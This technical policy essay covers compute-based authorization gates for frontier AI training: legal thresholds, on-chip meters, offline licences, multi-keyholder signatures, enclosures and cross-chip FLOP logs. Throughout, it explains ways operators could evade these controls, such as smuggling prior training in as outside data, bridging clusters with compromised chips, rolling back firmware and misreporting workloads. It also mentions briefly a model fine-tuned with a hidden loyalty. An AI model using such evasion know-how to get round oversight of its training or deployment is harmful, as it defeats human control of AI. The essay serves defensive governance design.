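Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another provider's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit is 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the example cluster reaches in 9.6 days. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure and the model poses systemic risk, the limit is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the cluster reaches in 23 hours.

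California nearly adopted a fixed threshold for fine-tuning in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered any fine-tuning of a covered model that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. SB 53, as Orrick summarizes it, has no separate threshold for fine-tuning and adds the operations used for modifications to those of the original run. On that reading, fine-tuning with 10²⁴ operations would turn a model trained with 9.95 × 10²⁵ operations into a frontier model.

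If the gate counts all the compute ever used on a model, every version after the model passes 10²⁶ FLOP is also above the line, and the developer would need new signatures for even the smallest correction. The one-third rule avoids this, but it misses the fine-tuning for a hidden loyalty described earlier, which used about 5,500 times less compute than a third of 10²⁶ FLOP. A compute line low enough to catch that fine-tuning would stop nearly all other fine-tuning too. It would be better to use something like the one-third rule for large modifications and leave small ones to the check on weights.

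### Operations at different precision

Chips can store a number in 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the example cluster doubled its speed by switching to 8-bit numbers and kept its 40% utilisation, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in 14.5 days. A gate that measured chip-hours and assumed 16-bit work would count only half of those operations.

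The European Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. This is consistent with the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens, which has no term for precision. Training the trillion-parameter model takes 10²⁶ operations in either format.

For a gate on capability, counting all operations equally is better than weighting each by its number of bits. US export controls use such weighting when they rate a chip's performance. With a 16-bit operation as the unit, an 8-bit run of 10²⁶ operations would count as 5 × 10²⁵, and a 4-bit run as 2.5 × 10²⁵. Weighting better reflects hardware use, but it would reward a developer for switching to shorter numbers, even if the resulting model were almost as good. The gate should also count integer operations, as California does. The AI Act's threshold mentions only floating-point operations, which might tempt a developer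 to do part of the training in integers.

### Asking before the line is crossed

The AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. The example cluster performs 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two weeks, so a developer that noticed only when it crossed the threshold could have trained to nearly six times that amount by the time the notice was due. A late report to the Commission does limited harm because the Commission can still examine the model, but keyholders who heard that late would be deciding whether to permit a model that already existed.

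An alternative is to require an advance declaration of training compute. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate this before a large pre-training run, since they have to reserve the chips anyway. It accepts an error of 30% of the reported figure, so a declared 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP could really be 10²⁶. An operator could underreport by about that much just by assuming 30% utilisation for the example cluster instead of 40%, which turns 10²⁶ into 7.5 × 10²⁵. Requiring a declaration also doesn't stop an operator from lying or never filing one.

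A running total detects undeclared runs if the meter works. The guidelines already call for providers whose estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute use. A gate based on this total would stop the chips at 10²⁶ FLOP, but the operator would still have the weights trained up to that point. The keyholders also need time to decide. If they take two weeks, the request must reach them by day 15 of the example run, at about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the cluster crosses in 2.9 days, the request would have to arrive 11 days before the run began.

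Approving a run in instalments gives the keyholders more than one chance to refuse. They might release 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a time, which the example cluster would use in 5.8 days at a cost of about $78 million. During each instalment, they could have the partly trained model tested before signing the next. But each run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need five decisions, so five runs a week would need 25. A keyholder could also exploit the delay, because by the fourth decision the developer has spent over $230 million and may concede a great deal to get the signature.

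A run near the threshold needs only one approval before it starts, for the declared compute plus a stated margin for error, with the running total as a backstop. Approving compute in instalments becomes worthwhile for much larger runs. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the example cluster would train for more than nine months, so the keyholders could make their decisions weeks apart and still test the model along the way.

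## Counting operations on a single chip

The running total used for an approval is the sum of the counts from each chip. On the example cluster, every chip should record 10²¹ FLOP by the end of the 29-day run, keep its count when switched off, and stop when it has used up its allowance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into a licence, a meter, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip once the meter shows more work than the licence permits.

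Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whose 2024 report Ansari summarises, described chips that drop to 1% of their performance, instead of stopping, when a licence expires. An operator could then still save its work. At that speed, 100,000 chips can do as much computation as 1,000 chips at full speed. They could fine-tune a hidden loyalty into the trillion-parameter model in about four hours, but would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The slowdown is therefore enough for a gate that covers only frontier-scale runs.

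### What a meter can count

A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. If the example chip's clock ticks 2 × 10⁹ times a second, its peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second equals 5 × 10⁵ FLOP per cycle. Multiplying the number of cycles by that figure, which must be set separately for each chip model, gives an upper bound on the work done. The bound holds even if the operator slows the clock, because the peak speed falls in proportion. It overestimates the work whenever the arithmetic circuits are waiting for data. It can be too low if a regulator uses the wrong figure for FLOP per cycle. For example, a chip that does twice as many operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers could exceed a bound calculated for 16-bit numbers.

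Counting arithmetic instructions comes closest to counting FLOP if the meter weights each instruction by its size. A single instruction can multiply blocks of numbers. Multiplying a 64 × 16 block by a 16 × 256 block takes 262,144 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 524,000 FLOP, which an unweighted meter would record as one instruction. A weighted count still overcounts by including recalculated results and the zeros that software adds to fill out a block, and it undercounts if the operator moves work to circuits that the meter doesn't cover. O'Gara and colleagues list floating-point and integer units as separate things to meter, and a gate that counts both kinds of operation would have to monitor both kinds of unit.

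Memory traffic, the number of bytes that move between the chip and its memory, can't be converted to operations at a fixed rate. Inference for a single conversation takes about one operation per byte, but training can take 300 or more because the chip reuses each number many times after loading it. So 3.3 × 10¹⁸ bytes could accompany 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of inference or 10²¹ FLOP of training. A regulator who applied the inference rate to every workload would miss frontier runs, while applying the training rate would lead them to stop chatbots. Memory traffic is more useful as a check on other counters, since a chip can't train a large model without moving a lot of data.

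Energy is easier to convert to operations, but the result is rough. The example cluster's 100 megawatts come to about 1,000 watts per chip, including its share of cooling and networking. Over 29 days, each chip accounts for 2.5 × 10⁹ joules, which gives 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. This conversion overestimates the operations of a chip that draws power while idle or mostly moving data. It underestimates them if the operator switches to number formats with fewer bits, runs the chips at a slower and more efficient speed, or buys a newer model. However, an inspector can measure energy outside the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider power readings difficult to falsify without physical modifications and suggest using them to check other measurements.

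*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes metering chip use by clock cycles. Every AI chip can count them, they track running time closely, and comparing several clocks on the same chip might expose tampering. The design is meant to enforce export controls by switching whole chips on or off, so it doesn't need a precise count of operations.

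### Offline licensing, step by step

Petrie's design is called offline licensing because the chip checks its licence without a network connection. It works as follows:

1. **Secure boot.** Before it starts, the chip checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware and that the firmware's version number is not below a minimum held in secure memory.
2. **Signature check.** The chip looks for a stored licence. The licence must name this particular chip, have a higher serial number than any licence the chip has used, and state a sensible allowance. Its signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
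3. **Allowance.** The chip records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the permitted cycles to its meter.
4. **Countdown.** The meter falls as the chip works.
5. **Halt.** At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.
6. **Renewal.** If it finds none, it displays an error and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

To get new licences, the owner sends the chips' identification numbers to the regulator, and an email could be enough. This also works for clusters that their owners keep off the internet for security. The owner can store several licences on each chip to avoid interruptions.

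Petrie's sample licence permits 10¹⁵ clock cycles. On the example chip, that lasts 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days, and the upper bound on the work is

10¹⁵ × 5 × 10⁵ = 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

At 40% utilisation the chip performs 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the bound is 2.5 times the actual count. The full 29-day run uses five licences per chip and has a bound of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP across the cluster. If the gate treated the bound as work done, it would stop the run after 11.6 days, when the actual total was only 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To allow for 8-bit arithmetic, the gate would have to double the bound, and would then stop the same 16-bit run after 5.8 days, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

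It seems better to use clock cycles only to clear jobs that are obviously too small to reach the threshold. At peak speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours, or 14 million with 8-bit numbers. No job under 14 million chip-hours can reach the threshold on these chips, however efficient its software, so only larger jobs would need a count of arithmetic instructions. If a regulator instead assumed 40% utilisation and multiplied the bound by 0.4, an operator that achieved 60% would reach 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the meter read 10²⁶.

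Switching the chip off wastes whatever remains of the current licence, because saving the balance would require rewritable memory that outsiders can't alter. An operator who restarted a chip one day into the sample licence would lose the other 4.8 days. Smaller licences would waste less, but they would fill the chip's record of spent licences sooner. Petrie suggests keeping that record in eFuses, microscopic fuses that the chip can permanently burn, and he thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burned one fuse, 100 fuses would last 19 months with the sample licence. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips stay in use for around three years, which would take about 190 fuses.

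A chip without suitable memory could instead generate a request containing a random number each time it starts. The regulator would sign the request, and the chip would accept only a reply with that number. The chip would not need a record of old licences to prevent their reuse, but every restart would depend on a prompt reply from the regulator.

### Signatures from several keyholders

To reduce the damage from a stolen key, Petrie wanted several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, to sign each licence. Keyholders could authorize a run the same way. The example run needs 500,000 licences, so they would approve the run once and have their computers sign each licence.

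Anyone with the manufacturer's firmware key could get around all of these safeguards by signing firmware that ignores licences, which secure boot would accept. Petrie mentions that an attacker might steal this key or persuade an employee to insert a backdoor. In a coup, a government might order the company to sign such firmware. A gate meant to prevent a coup would therefore need to require the keyholders' signatures on firmware updates as well as on licences.

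Petrie's licences also cover every use of a chip, including weather models. To leave ordinary work alone, the keyholders could have routine licences issued automatically and reserve their own signatures for large runs. But an operator could save up routine licences and use them for training. Petrie would therefore require signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before it gets more. This limits the stockpile, though the evidence doesn't show what the chip used the licences for.

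### Counters that chips already have

Much of the measuring equipment already exists. Ansari reports that Kulp and colleagues found counters on the H100 for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and power. The chip also counts traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, and over PCIe, the standard connection to the rest of a server. Engineers use these counters to find out why a program is slow.

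For that purpose, users need to be able to control and reset the counters. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a secure meter must allow this only at permitted moments, such as when a licence is renewed. Kulp and colleagues' proposal would also need extra logic to compare the count with a licensed maximum. A patent by Pabalkar (2021), *Metering GPU workload with real time feedback*, describes a similar method in which software or firmware meters a graphics chip's workload, but to keep its power use within a budget. Nvidia owns the patent, but that doesn't prove that any product uses the method.

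A secure meter must also keep its count when the power goes off. Memory that retains data without power is slow and wears out with frequent writing, so a chip can't use it to record every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count about once an hour and adding a capacitor, which stores enough electricity for one last save if the power fails. Without a capacitor, the chip could add 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to the count each time it starts. That is an hour of operations at the example chip's peak, so it would cover any lost since the last save. A dozen restarts during the 29-day run would inflate the chip's count by about 4%, which is small compared with the error from counting clock cycles.

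### Intel On Demand

Intel has already sold server processors with licensed and metered functions, through its On Demand service for fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon chips. Under the "activation" model, a customer bought a one-time licence for a feature already built into the processor, such as a circuit that speeds up moving data. The manufacturer could switch the feature on in the factory, or the customer could do so after purchase. Under the "consumption" model, customers paid through companies such as HPE and Lenovo for what they used.

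The Linux kernel documentation describes two records that software could read from these processors. A state certificate contained information about the current licences, and a meter certificate contained usage figures for the licensed features. Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features* reported that Linux 6.2 added support for reading the meter certificates, mainly to prepare for the pay-per-use model.

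This is a precedent for the licence and the meter, but the stakes were much lower. The licences covered extra features, and a customer who cheated would have gained a faster server. An operator that evades an authorization gate may gain exclusive control of the most capable AI model in the world, so it would spend far more on the attempt. Intel could also rely on contracts and courts, which would be of little use against a government that is seizing power.

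The precedent may also have ended. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative*, which uses the service's earlier name, relayed a Phoronix report that Intel had archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. The article inferred that Intel had abandoned the project, though Intel had not announced this. Poor sales would explain such a decision as well as a technical fault.

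### Protecting the count from the chip's owner

A digital signature shows which chip sent a reading and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the number was correct when the chip signed it. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want to protect the whole path from the counter to the component that signs. That component must also keep its private key where the owner can't copy it, because anyone with a copy could sign false readings. The inspector can send a fresh random number for the chip to sign with the count, which prevents the owner from passing off an old reading as new, known as replay. Even authentic readings may reveal confidential details about a model.

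The owner might also try to restore an earlier state of the chip. Loading old firmware from before the meter existed is called rollback, and the minimum version number in step 1 prevents it. But if the manufacturer releases a version with a security flaw, the owner can still exploit it on any chip whose minimum hasn't been raised since. Petrie proposes that chips report their minimum in a signed attestation. Restoring old memory contents could also make a spent licence look unused. Signing the record wouldn't prevent this, because the old record also has a valid signature. Recording spent licences by burning fuses would prevent it, because a burned fuse can't be restored.

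Petrie also describes physical attacks, in which an attacker interferes with the meter's wiring, bypasses the check that compares the meter with the allowance, or disables the halt. Separate meters make interference harder if the chip compares their readings. A mismatch must have a consequence, such as cancelling the rest of the licence, or the attacker could try again. Petrie worries most about attacks that are easy to repeat on thousands of chips. An attack that takes a specialist a day per chip would need 1,000 specialists for 100 days to unlock every chip in the example cluster.

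An enclosure around the chip adds another layer of protection. O'Gara and colleagues call an enclosure tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly see that someone has opened it. Tamper-responsive enclosures also react to the intrusion, for example by deleting keys. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient to verify how someone has used a chip. To guarantee how it will be used in the future, they want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently before an attacker can get past the controls.

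An authorization gate has to prevent future use, so relying on tamper evidence alone is dangerous because tampering may be discovered too late. The example run takes 29 days, so an inspector who came every two months might find the broken seals only after the model was finished. Continuously running cameras, which data centres usually have already, could shorten the delay. Faster detection would deter a company that fears being caught, but plotters who expect to be in power by the time anyone objects would probably open the enclosures anyway.

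A tamper-responsive enclosure might contain a fine mesh of conductors whose electrical properties change when someone cuts it. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to destroy the chip in response. Capacitors could send a damaging surge through it, which would be simple enough to add to existing designs. Thousands or millions of antifuses, which are connections that a high voltage makes permanent, would also work, but designers would have to build them into the chip. Both methods need a battery to protect an unplugged chip.

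The best commercial enclosures protect small security processors. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest physical security rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though an older IBM model had been broken. These enclosures are hard to adapt to AI chips because up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip must escape through the protective layer. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

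False alarms would also be expensive. If each enclosure destroyed its chip by mistake once in 1,000 years, the example cluster would still lose about 100 chips a year, or about eight during the 29-day run. Deleting the chip's keys instead would cost less if the manufacturer could later inspect the chip and restore the keys, but an attacker with the manufacturer's help could restore them too.

### How soon enough chips could have meters

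Firmware is the quickest option because it can reach chips that customers already own. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, with deployment possible within a year. He inferred that the H100 has the necessary security features because Nvidia's documentation mentions secure boot and rollback protection, but it was unclear how much space remained to record used licences. His estimate depends on the manufacturer's cooperation, because only it can sign the firmware. A firmware meter also relies on the chip's existing defences against physical attack, which the manufacturer did not design to stop the owner.

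Owners of existing chips would also have to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments could compel them to, or make the update a condition for buying more chips. An owner who already had enough chips could refuse. The gate would then have to treat every chip without a meter as unlicensed, a rule that only inspectors or the data centre could enforce.

A retrofitted device needs less help from the manufacturer. It could replace a server's network card, which already carries data between that server's chips and the rest of the cluster, or use a spare PCIe slot to read a chip's memory. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, partly because some large operators already install their own. Retrofitted devices are easier to disconnect, so they need an enclosure around both the chip and the device. A network card would also have to infer the number of operations from the data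 it handles or rely on counters inside the chip, because it can't count operations directly.

Meters built into the chip itself would be the hardest to bypass. For the design with thousands of built-in switches, Ansari reports that each switch needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Space is therefore less of an obstacle than time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the features to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier training, based on Epoch AI's data on how quickly new chip generations have replaced old ones. The whole process would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start work in earnest.

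If work started in October 2026, integrated meters would cover frontier training between mid-2030 and late 2034. The one-to-four-year figure is a rough guess, because Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules. The rest of the estimate assumes that the world's stock of computing power keeps growing as fast as it has. If growth slowed, old chips would stay competitive for longer and the wait would increase. Ansari adopts an estimate of 5.5 to 8 years in total, which has a similar maximum but a longer minimum.

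Ansari suggests adapted performance counters for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, and enclosed processors for international verification. Until the enclosed processors are available, counters could at least meter the cloud providers' customers.

### Prototypes, vendor features and laws

No complete flexHEG device was publicly known by April 2026, but Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements. Because it measures from outside the chip, it has the same conversion problems as any other energy meter. They also describe work by the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security on software that uses the security keys in processors to sign a record of how a developer trained a model. Such a record can support a developer's account of a run, but it can't stop the developer from training another model without the software. In April 2025, Nvidia's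 early-access version of the underlying security feature covered only one server at a time.

Legislators have been cautious about chips that switch themselves off. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the Chip Security Act, a US bill on advanced chips. The draft avoids mandatory "kill switches" and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. It leaves performance throttling and remote reporting to a later feasibility study. A licence that automatically halts a chip might conflict with the due-process rule, unless the law treated the keyholders' decision as sufficient process.

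Manufacturers could still have a commercial reason to build meters. CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, recommended that the US Commerce Department define security and governance features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. Petrie makes a similar suggestion. However, the incentive would be strongest for chips sold abroad. A government that wanted to train a model in secret could use chips sold at home, which would need no exemption and might have no meter.

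## Adding up the count across all chips in a run

A chip in the example run and a chip that spent the same 29 days simulating the weather by itself both end with a count of 10²¹ FLOP, so the gate also needs a list of which chips worked on a run to add up its total. The operator could provide that list, but an operator trying to hide a large run would leave chips out.

In the section "Guarantee Example: Multi-Accelerator FLOP Counting", Petrie and Aarne describe a way to calculate the total without such a list. Each chip keeps a log of all the computation that could have influenced the data it holds, and sends the log with any data it passes on. Petrie and colleagues call these records receipts. An inspector could trace them back from a finished model to the random numbers its training started from.

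### How the log works

The design needs a flexHEG processor on the only path by which data enters or leaves the chip. Petrie and Aarne call this an interlock. It reads the chip's own count from a meter like those described earlier, then works as follows:

1. The operator switches every chip off for long enough to erase its memory, then on again.
2. Each interlock gives its chip a new session number and sets the count for that session to zero.
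3. When the chip sends data, the interlock puts its whole log in front. The log has one entry for each source, with the FLOP performed there.
4. The receiving interlock adds any source missing from its own log. If both logs list a source, it keeps the higher figure.

Suppose chips A, B and C train a small model together. A does 4 units of work and sends the result to B and C. B does 3 units, C does 2, and both send their results back. A combines them and does 1 more unit. The chips have done 10 units in all. The table compares the log with naive addition, in which each chip sends a single running total and the recipient adds it to its own.

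| Event | Naive total | Log |
|---|---|---|
| A does 4 units | 4 | A 4 |
| B receives A's result and does 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | A 4, B 3 |
| C receives A's result and does 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 | A 4, C 2 |
| A receives both results | 4 + 7 + 6 = 17 | A 4, B 3, C 2 |
| A does 1 more unit | 18 | A 5, B 3, C 2 (sum 10) |

Naive addition counts A's first 4 units three times, and the error grows quickly. After a second identical round, the naive total would be 85 units, although the chips would have done only 20. If each unit were 10¹⁵ FLOP, the naive total would pass 10²⁶ FLOP before the 20th round, while the true total would still be below 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

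Reading the three meters at the end would also give 10, but only if the inspector knew that no other chip had taken part. With the log, the inspector doesn't need to know this, because each chip's entry travels with its results. The weather chip's log has a single entry of 10²¹ FLOP, so the gate does not stop it. In the training run, the chips keep combining their gradients, the changes to the weights that each chip computes, so every log soon lists all 100,000 chips.

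A chip's log can be slightly out of date. If each chip receives updates from all the others every 10 seconds, its log omits at most 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.0004% of the threshold. A chip might also keep computing while it sends a long message, so the end of the message may include work that the log at the front omits. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for this work to the log in advance and halts the message if the chip exceeds it. This error doesn't accumulate, because recipients keep the highest figure instead of adding the figures together.

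### How large the log gets

Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count, so Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million sources would take about 30 megabytes. The example cluster's log would take 2.8 megabytes. They roughly estimate that recording every operation on 100,000 chips would instead produce a gigabyte every second, or 2.5 million gigabytes over 29 days.

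Petrie and Aarne consider 30 megabytes insignificant because chips typically exchange gigabytes. That holds for large transfers, but adding the example cluster's log to a one-megabyte message would make it almost four times as long. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate nodes could summarise groups of chips. If each rack of 72 chips counted as one source, the log would shrink to about 1,400 entries and 39 kilobytes. The groups must never overlap, because overlap would bring back the double-counting. An interlock built into a network card would need this grouping anyway, since it can't detect what the chips in a rack exchange over NVLink.

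### Earlier work hidden in outside data

Suppose the operator trains a model for 26 days, using 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and saves the weights. The operator then restarts the chips and loads the weights as if they were ordinary data. The new log starts at zero. After another 26 days, the model has had 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, but each log shows only half of that.

A model's weights need to come with a record of the compute used to train them. In Petrie and Aarne's design, data that leaves the cluster can include a signed certificate with the detailed log, so that later chips can add the old entries to their own. The gate could also use these certificates to count the compute behind merged models. Suppose two models share an ancestor trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and each has had 3 × 10²⁵ more. Adding their totals gives 1.8 × 10²⁶, which counts the ancestor twice. The logs show that the ancestor's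 entries are the same, so the gate can count them once and get the correct total of 1.2 × 10²⁶.

An operator could simply throw the certificate away, so the interlock has to be suspicious of any data without one. Petrie and Aarne offer three ways to handle it:

- An auditor inspects the data, perhaps by sampling, and attests that people produced it. The interlock records a hash, a short digital fingerprint, which must match the auditor's. This is hard to do for text from the web, which now includes a lot of output from language models.
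- The data has to wait. If chips halt at 10²⁶ FLOP and outside data must be three months old, Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10²⁷ through consecutive runs would take at least 30 months. For runs side by side, which have to exchange data constantly, they think a delay of seconds might be enough.
- The interlock lets in small amounts without explanation, but keeps a total of them.

Any allowance for small amounts of incoming data would have to be very small. At two bytes per weight, the trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, and its training text, at about four bytes per token, takes up 67 terabytes. An allowance of 3% would therefore be enough to bring in an entire earlier model. Chatbots are a harder case because nobody can audit users' messages or hold them back for three months. If 100 million users each type 5,000 tokens a day, they also send about 2 terabytes, so a cluster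 that serves the public could take in a hidden model within a day.

Open models raise a different problem because they come without a log. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters built by further training Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, and leaves Qwen's own training out of the compute total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) defends this kind of exemption because records of where open models came from are often inconsistent and anyone can easily get the models. It would let regulators count the earlier training if the developer itself released the model shortly before the project, for example within six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-trained model and continue training it without counting the earlier compute.

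Fully exempting the open model's original training would be too lenient for a rule meant to prevent coups. A plotter could add 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to an open model trained with the same amount, and would then have a private model with 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training. It would be safer to apply the one-third rule here too, and count the open model's original training once the additional training exceeds a third of it. The amount of compute used to train the open model would have to be an estimate.

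### Tying the run to a declared set of chips

The log is complete only if every chip that contributes has an interlock. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could report selectively unless an inspector knows which devices were in the cluster. Petrie and Aarne's answer is to encrypt all traffic between chips and give the keys only to chips that the operator has declared. They call this encrypted cluster formation:

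1. The operator declares which chips may send data to which, using each chip's identification number.
2. Each flexHEG processor obtains the public keys of the chips on its list. It either requests them from an outside body, which must approve the connections, or finds them in a stored table.
3. Each processor generates a random session key, with which it will encrypt everything its chip sends.
4. It encrypts this session key with the recipients' public keys and sends it to them.
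5. The recipients decrypt the session key, check the sender's approval if the rules require it, and use the key to read incoming data.

An undeclared chip can't read the traffic, and the interlocks would have to treat anything it sends as outside data. For multi-party authorization, requesting the keys from an outside body is the better option, because the keyholders would learn before the run began that someone was connecting 100,000 chips. They could also limit how long the connections stay open. A stored table of keys works without outside contact, but it gives the keyholders no warning.

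The list can't stay fixed for a month. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chips in large clusters fail often enough that the operator will need to replace some, and each replacement would require new keys. Some network switches also add up gradients in transit, so those switches have to decrypt the gradients and would need their own flexHEG processors.

A bigger weakness is that each chip uses the same session key to encrypt its traffic to every recipient. An attacker who breaks into one recipient can read anything that recipient's senders transmit, or forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with a private key, which would expose forgeries.

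O'Gara and colleagues describe an attack in which a few compromised chips carry averaged gradients between two supposedly separate clusters. Two halves of the example cluster could then train one model to 10²⁶ FLOP, while each half's log recorded only 5 × 10²⁵. The attacker would only have to open the chips that link the two halves, not all 100,000.

Encryption also takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations for each byte, and compare this with the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second that an H100 can perform on 8-bit integers. NVLink carries up to 900 × 10⁹ bytes per second, so encrypting all of its traffic would take

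900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

of the chip's capacity. They get about 0.5% for PCIe and 11% for traffic between the chip and its memory. (Their printed formula for PCIe repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but 0.5% is correct for the 128 × 10⁹ bytes per second they give elsewhere.) These are order-of-magnitude calculations, not measurements, and dedicated circuits could lower the cost. If the 3% came entirely out of training time, the example run would last about a day longer. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne think developers would tolerate a 1–2% increase in cost in normal circumstances and 5% if regulations demanded it.

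### Plain accounting

Developers already add up their compute without any of this equipment. Chen and colleagues used the European Commission's hardware method, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, peak speed and average utilisation. They applied it to each stage of training and added the results, which came to 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. During reinforcement learning, 32 further chips ran a judge model that graded the answers, and Chen and colleagues counted these chips as separate blocks.

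The least certain input is utilisation. Chen and colleagues estimated it from the training of a smaller model, at 35% ± 16.5 points for one stage of reinforcement learning and 56% ± 19 points for the other. If both estimates were wrong by the full margin in the same direction, the total could be as low as about 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP or as high as about 5.4 × 10²³. This uncertainty hardly matters for a model estimated at less than 1/200 of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, but close to the threshold it could affect whether a developer had to ask for authorization.

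A data centre's owner can also easily falsify plain accounting. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a developer claims to use 80% of its chips for inference and 20% for training, when the whole facility is working on one training run. On the example cluster, that developer would report 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. Casper and colleagues would require developers to itemise their activities in a report, describing each one and showing how they calculated the compute it used. An auditor could check such a report for contradictions, but would still depend heavily on the developer's records.

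A cloud provider is in a better position because it can see which of its chips are exchanging data. It would probably notice if a customer's supposed inference chips were all connected to a training job. It may still miss a customer who presents one long run as several unrelated ones.

For cloud customers, the provider's ordinary accounting is good enough to start with and is available now. The log is worth the effort mainly when the operator owns the hardware, but it will take much longer to develop. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, expect flexHEG devices to need several years of research. Petrie and Aarne estimate that software for basic checks, such as a FLOP total, would take four person-years, and that designing a trustworthy processor to run it would take another 10 to 40.

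### When unrelated jobs become one run

The log includes everything that could have contributed to a result, whether or not it did. Suppose the example cluster spends a month on 10,000 unrelated jobs of 10²² FLOP each, with 100 jobs running at a time. All of them use a search service that runs on a few of the cluster's chips. Every query carries the log of the job that sent it, so the service's log accumulates the history of all the jobs, and every answer passes that log on. By the end of the month, a new job would receive a log of almost 10²⁶ FLOP with its first answer, and the gate would soon stop it.

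Under this rule, even a single byte passes on the sender's whole history. This errs on the side of security, since an intact log tends to overstate a run's total and rarely understates it. But the gate is also meant to leave ordinary work alone, and it fails to do so if it stops a weather model because of a shared search service.

Restarting the chips between jobs removes the history they hold in memory. The jobs in this example last seven hours, so a ten-minute restart would waste a little over 2% of the time. Restarting the chips wouldn't help with the search service unless the service restarted too. The interlocks could also ignore small messages between jobs and keep a total of what they had ignored, as they would for unexplained data from outside. The allowance for any pair of jobs would have to stay far below the 2 terabytes of a large model's weights.

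Petrie and Aarne's most ambitious proposal is to record the operations that produced each piece of data. This would be more exact, and could show that a search result never reached the weather model's calculations. They expect it to require about 24 person-years of work in addition to the processor. It would not measure how much a contribution mattered, so one sentence from another job and a full set of its weights would both count as inputs.

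Until such a record exists, the gate should let a run continue without further questions if its log adds up to less than 10²⁶ FLOP and all its outside data is accounted for. If the log adds up to more, the operator should have a chance to show that some entries belong to other jobs. The operator can do this entry by entry because the log lists each source separately.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

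The chips used to generate, grade and train on answers in reinforcement learning all exchange results, so the log includes these chips even if no one declares them. For the Thomson model, the judge's chips account for nearly 6% of the total.

If a judge's weights have a certificate, the log also adds all the compute that went into the judge to the total for any model that learns from its grades, even though a grade may be only a few bytes long. If the judge took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, any such model would cross the threshold, however small. The European Commission excludes the training of reward models, so for a small model trained with 10²² FLOP, the log's total would be about 10,000 times the Commission's.

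Failed answers are less of a problem. Petrie and Aarne concede that the log may miss work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at synthetic data. But the count covers the whole session, so if a chip discards nine answers and sends the tenth, it reports the work for all ten. To hide the failures, the operator would have to restart the chip before it sent anything else, which would take far longer than generating most answers.

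Models that use outside tools during training are harder to deal with. Thomson was trained to do legal research by calling document services, and it queried them live when the local store didn't have the material. A reply required within seconds can't wait three months or go through an audit first. The reply might also come from another AI model, whose compute would not appear in any log. The interlock could let such replies in only under the allowance for unexplained data.

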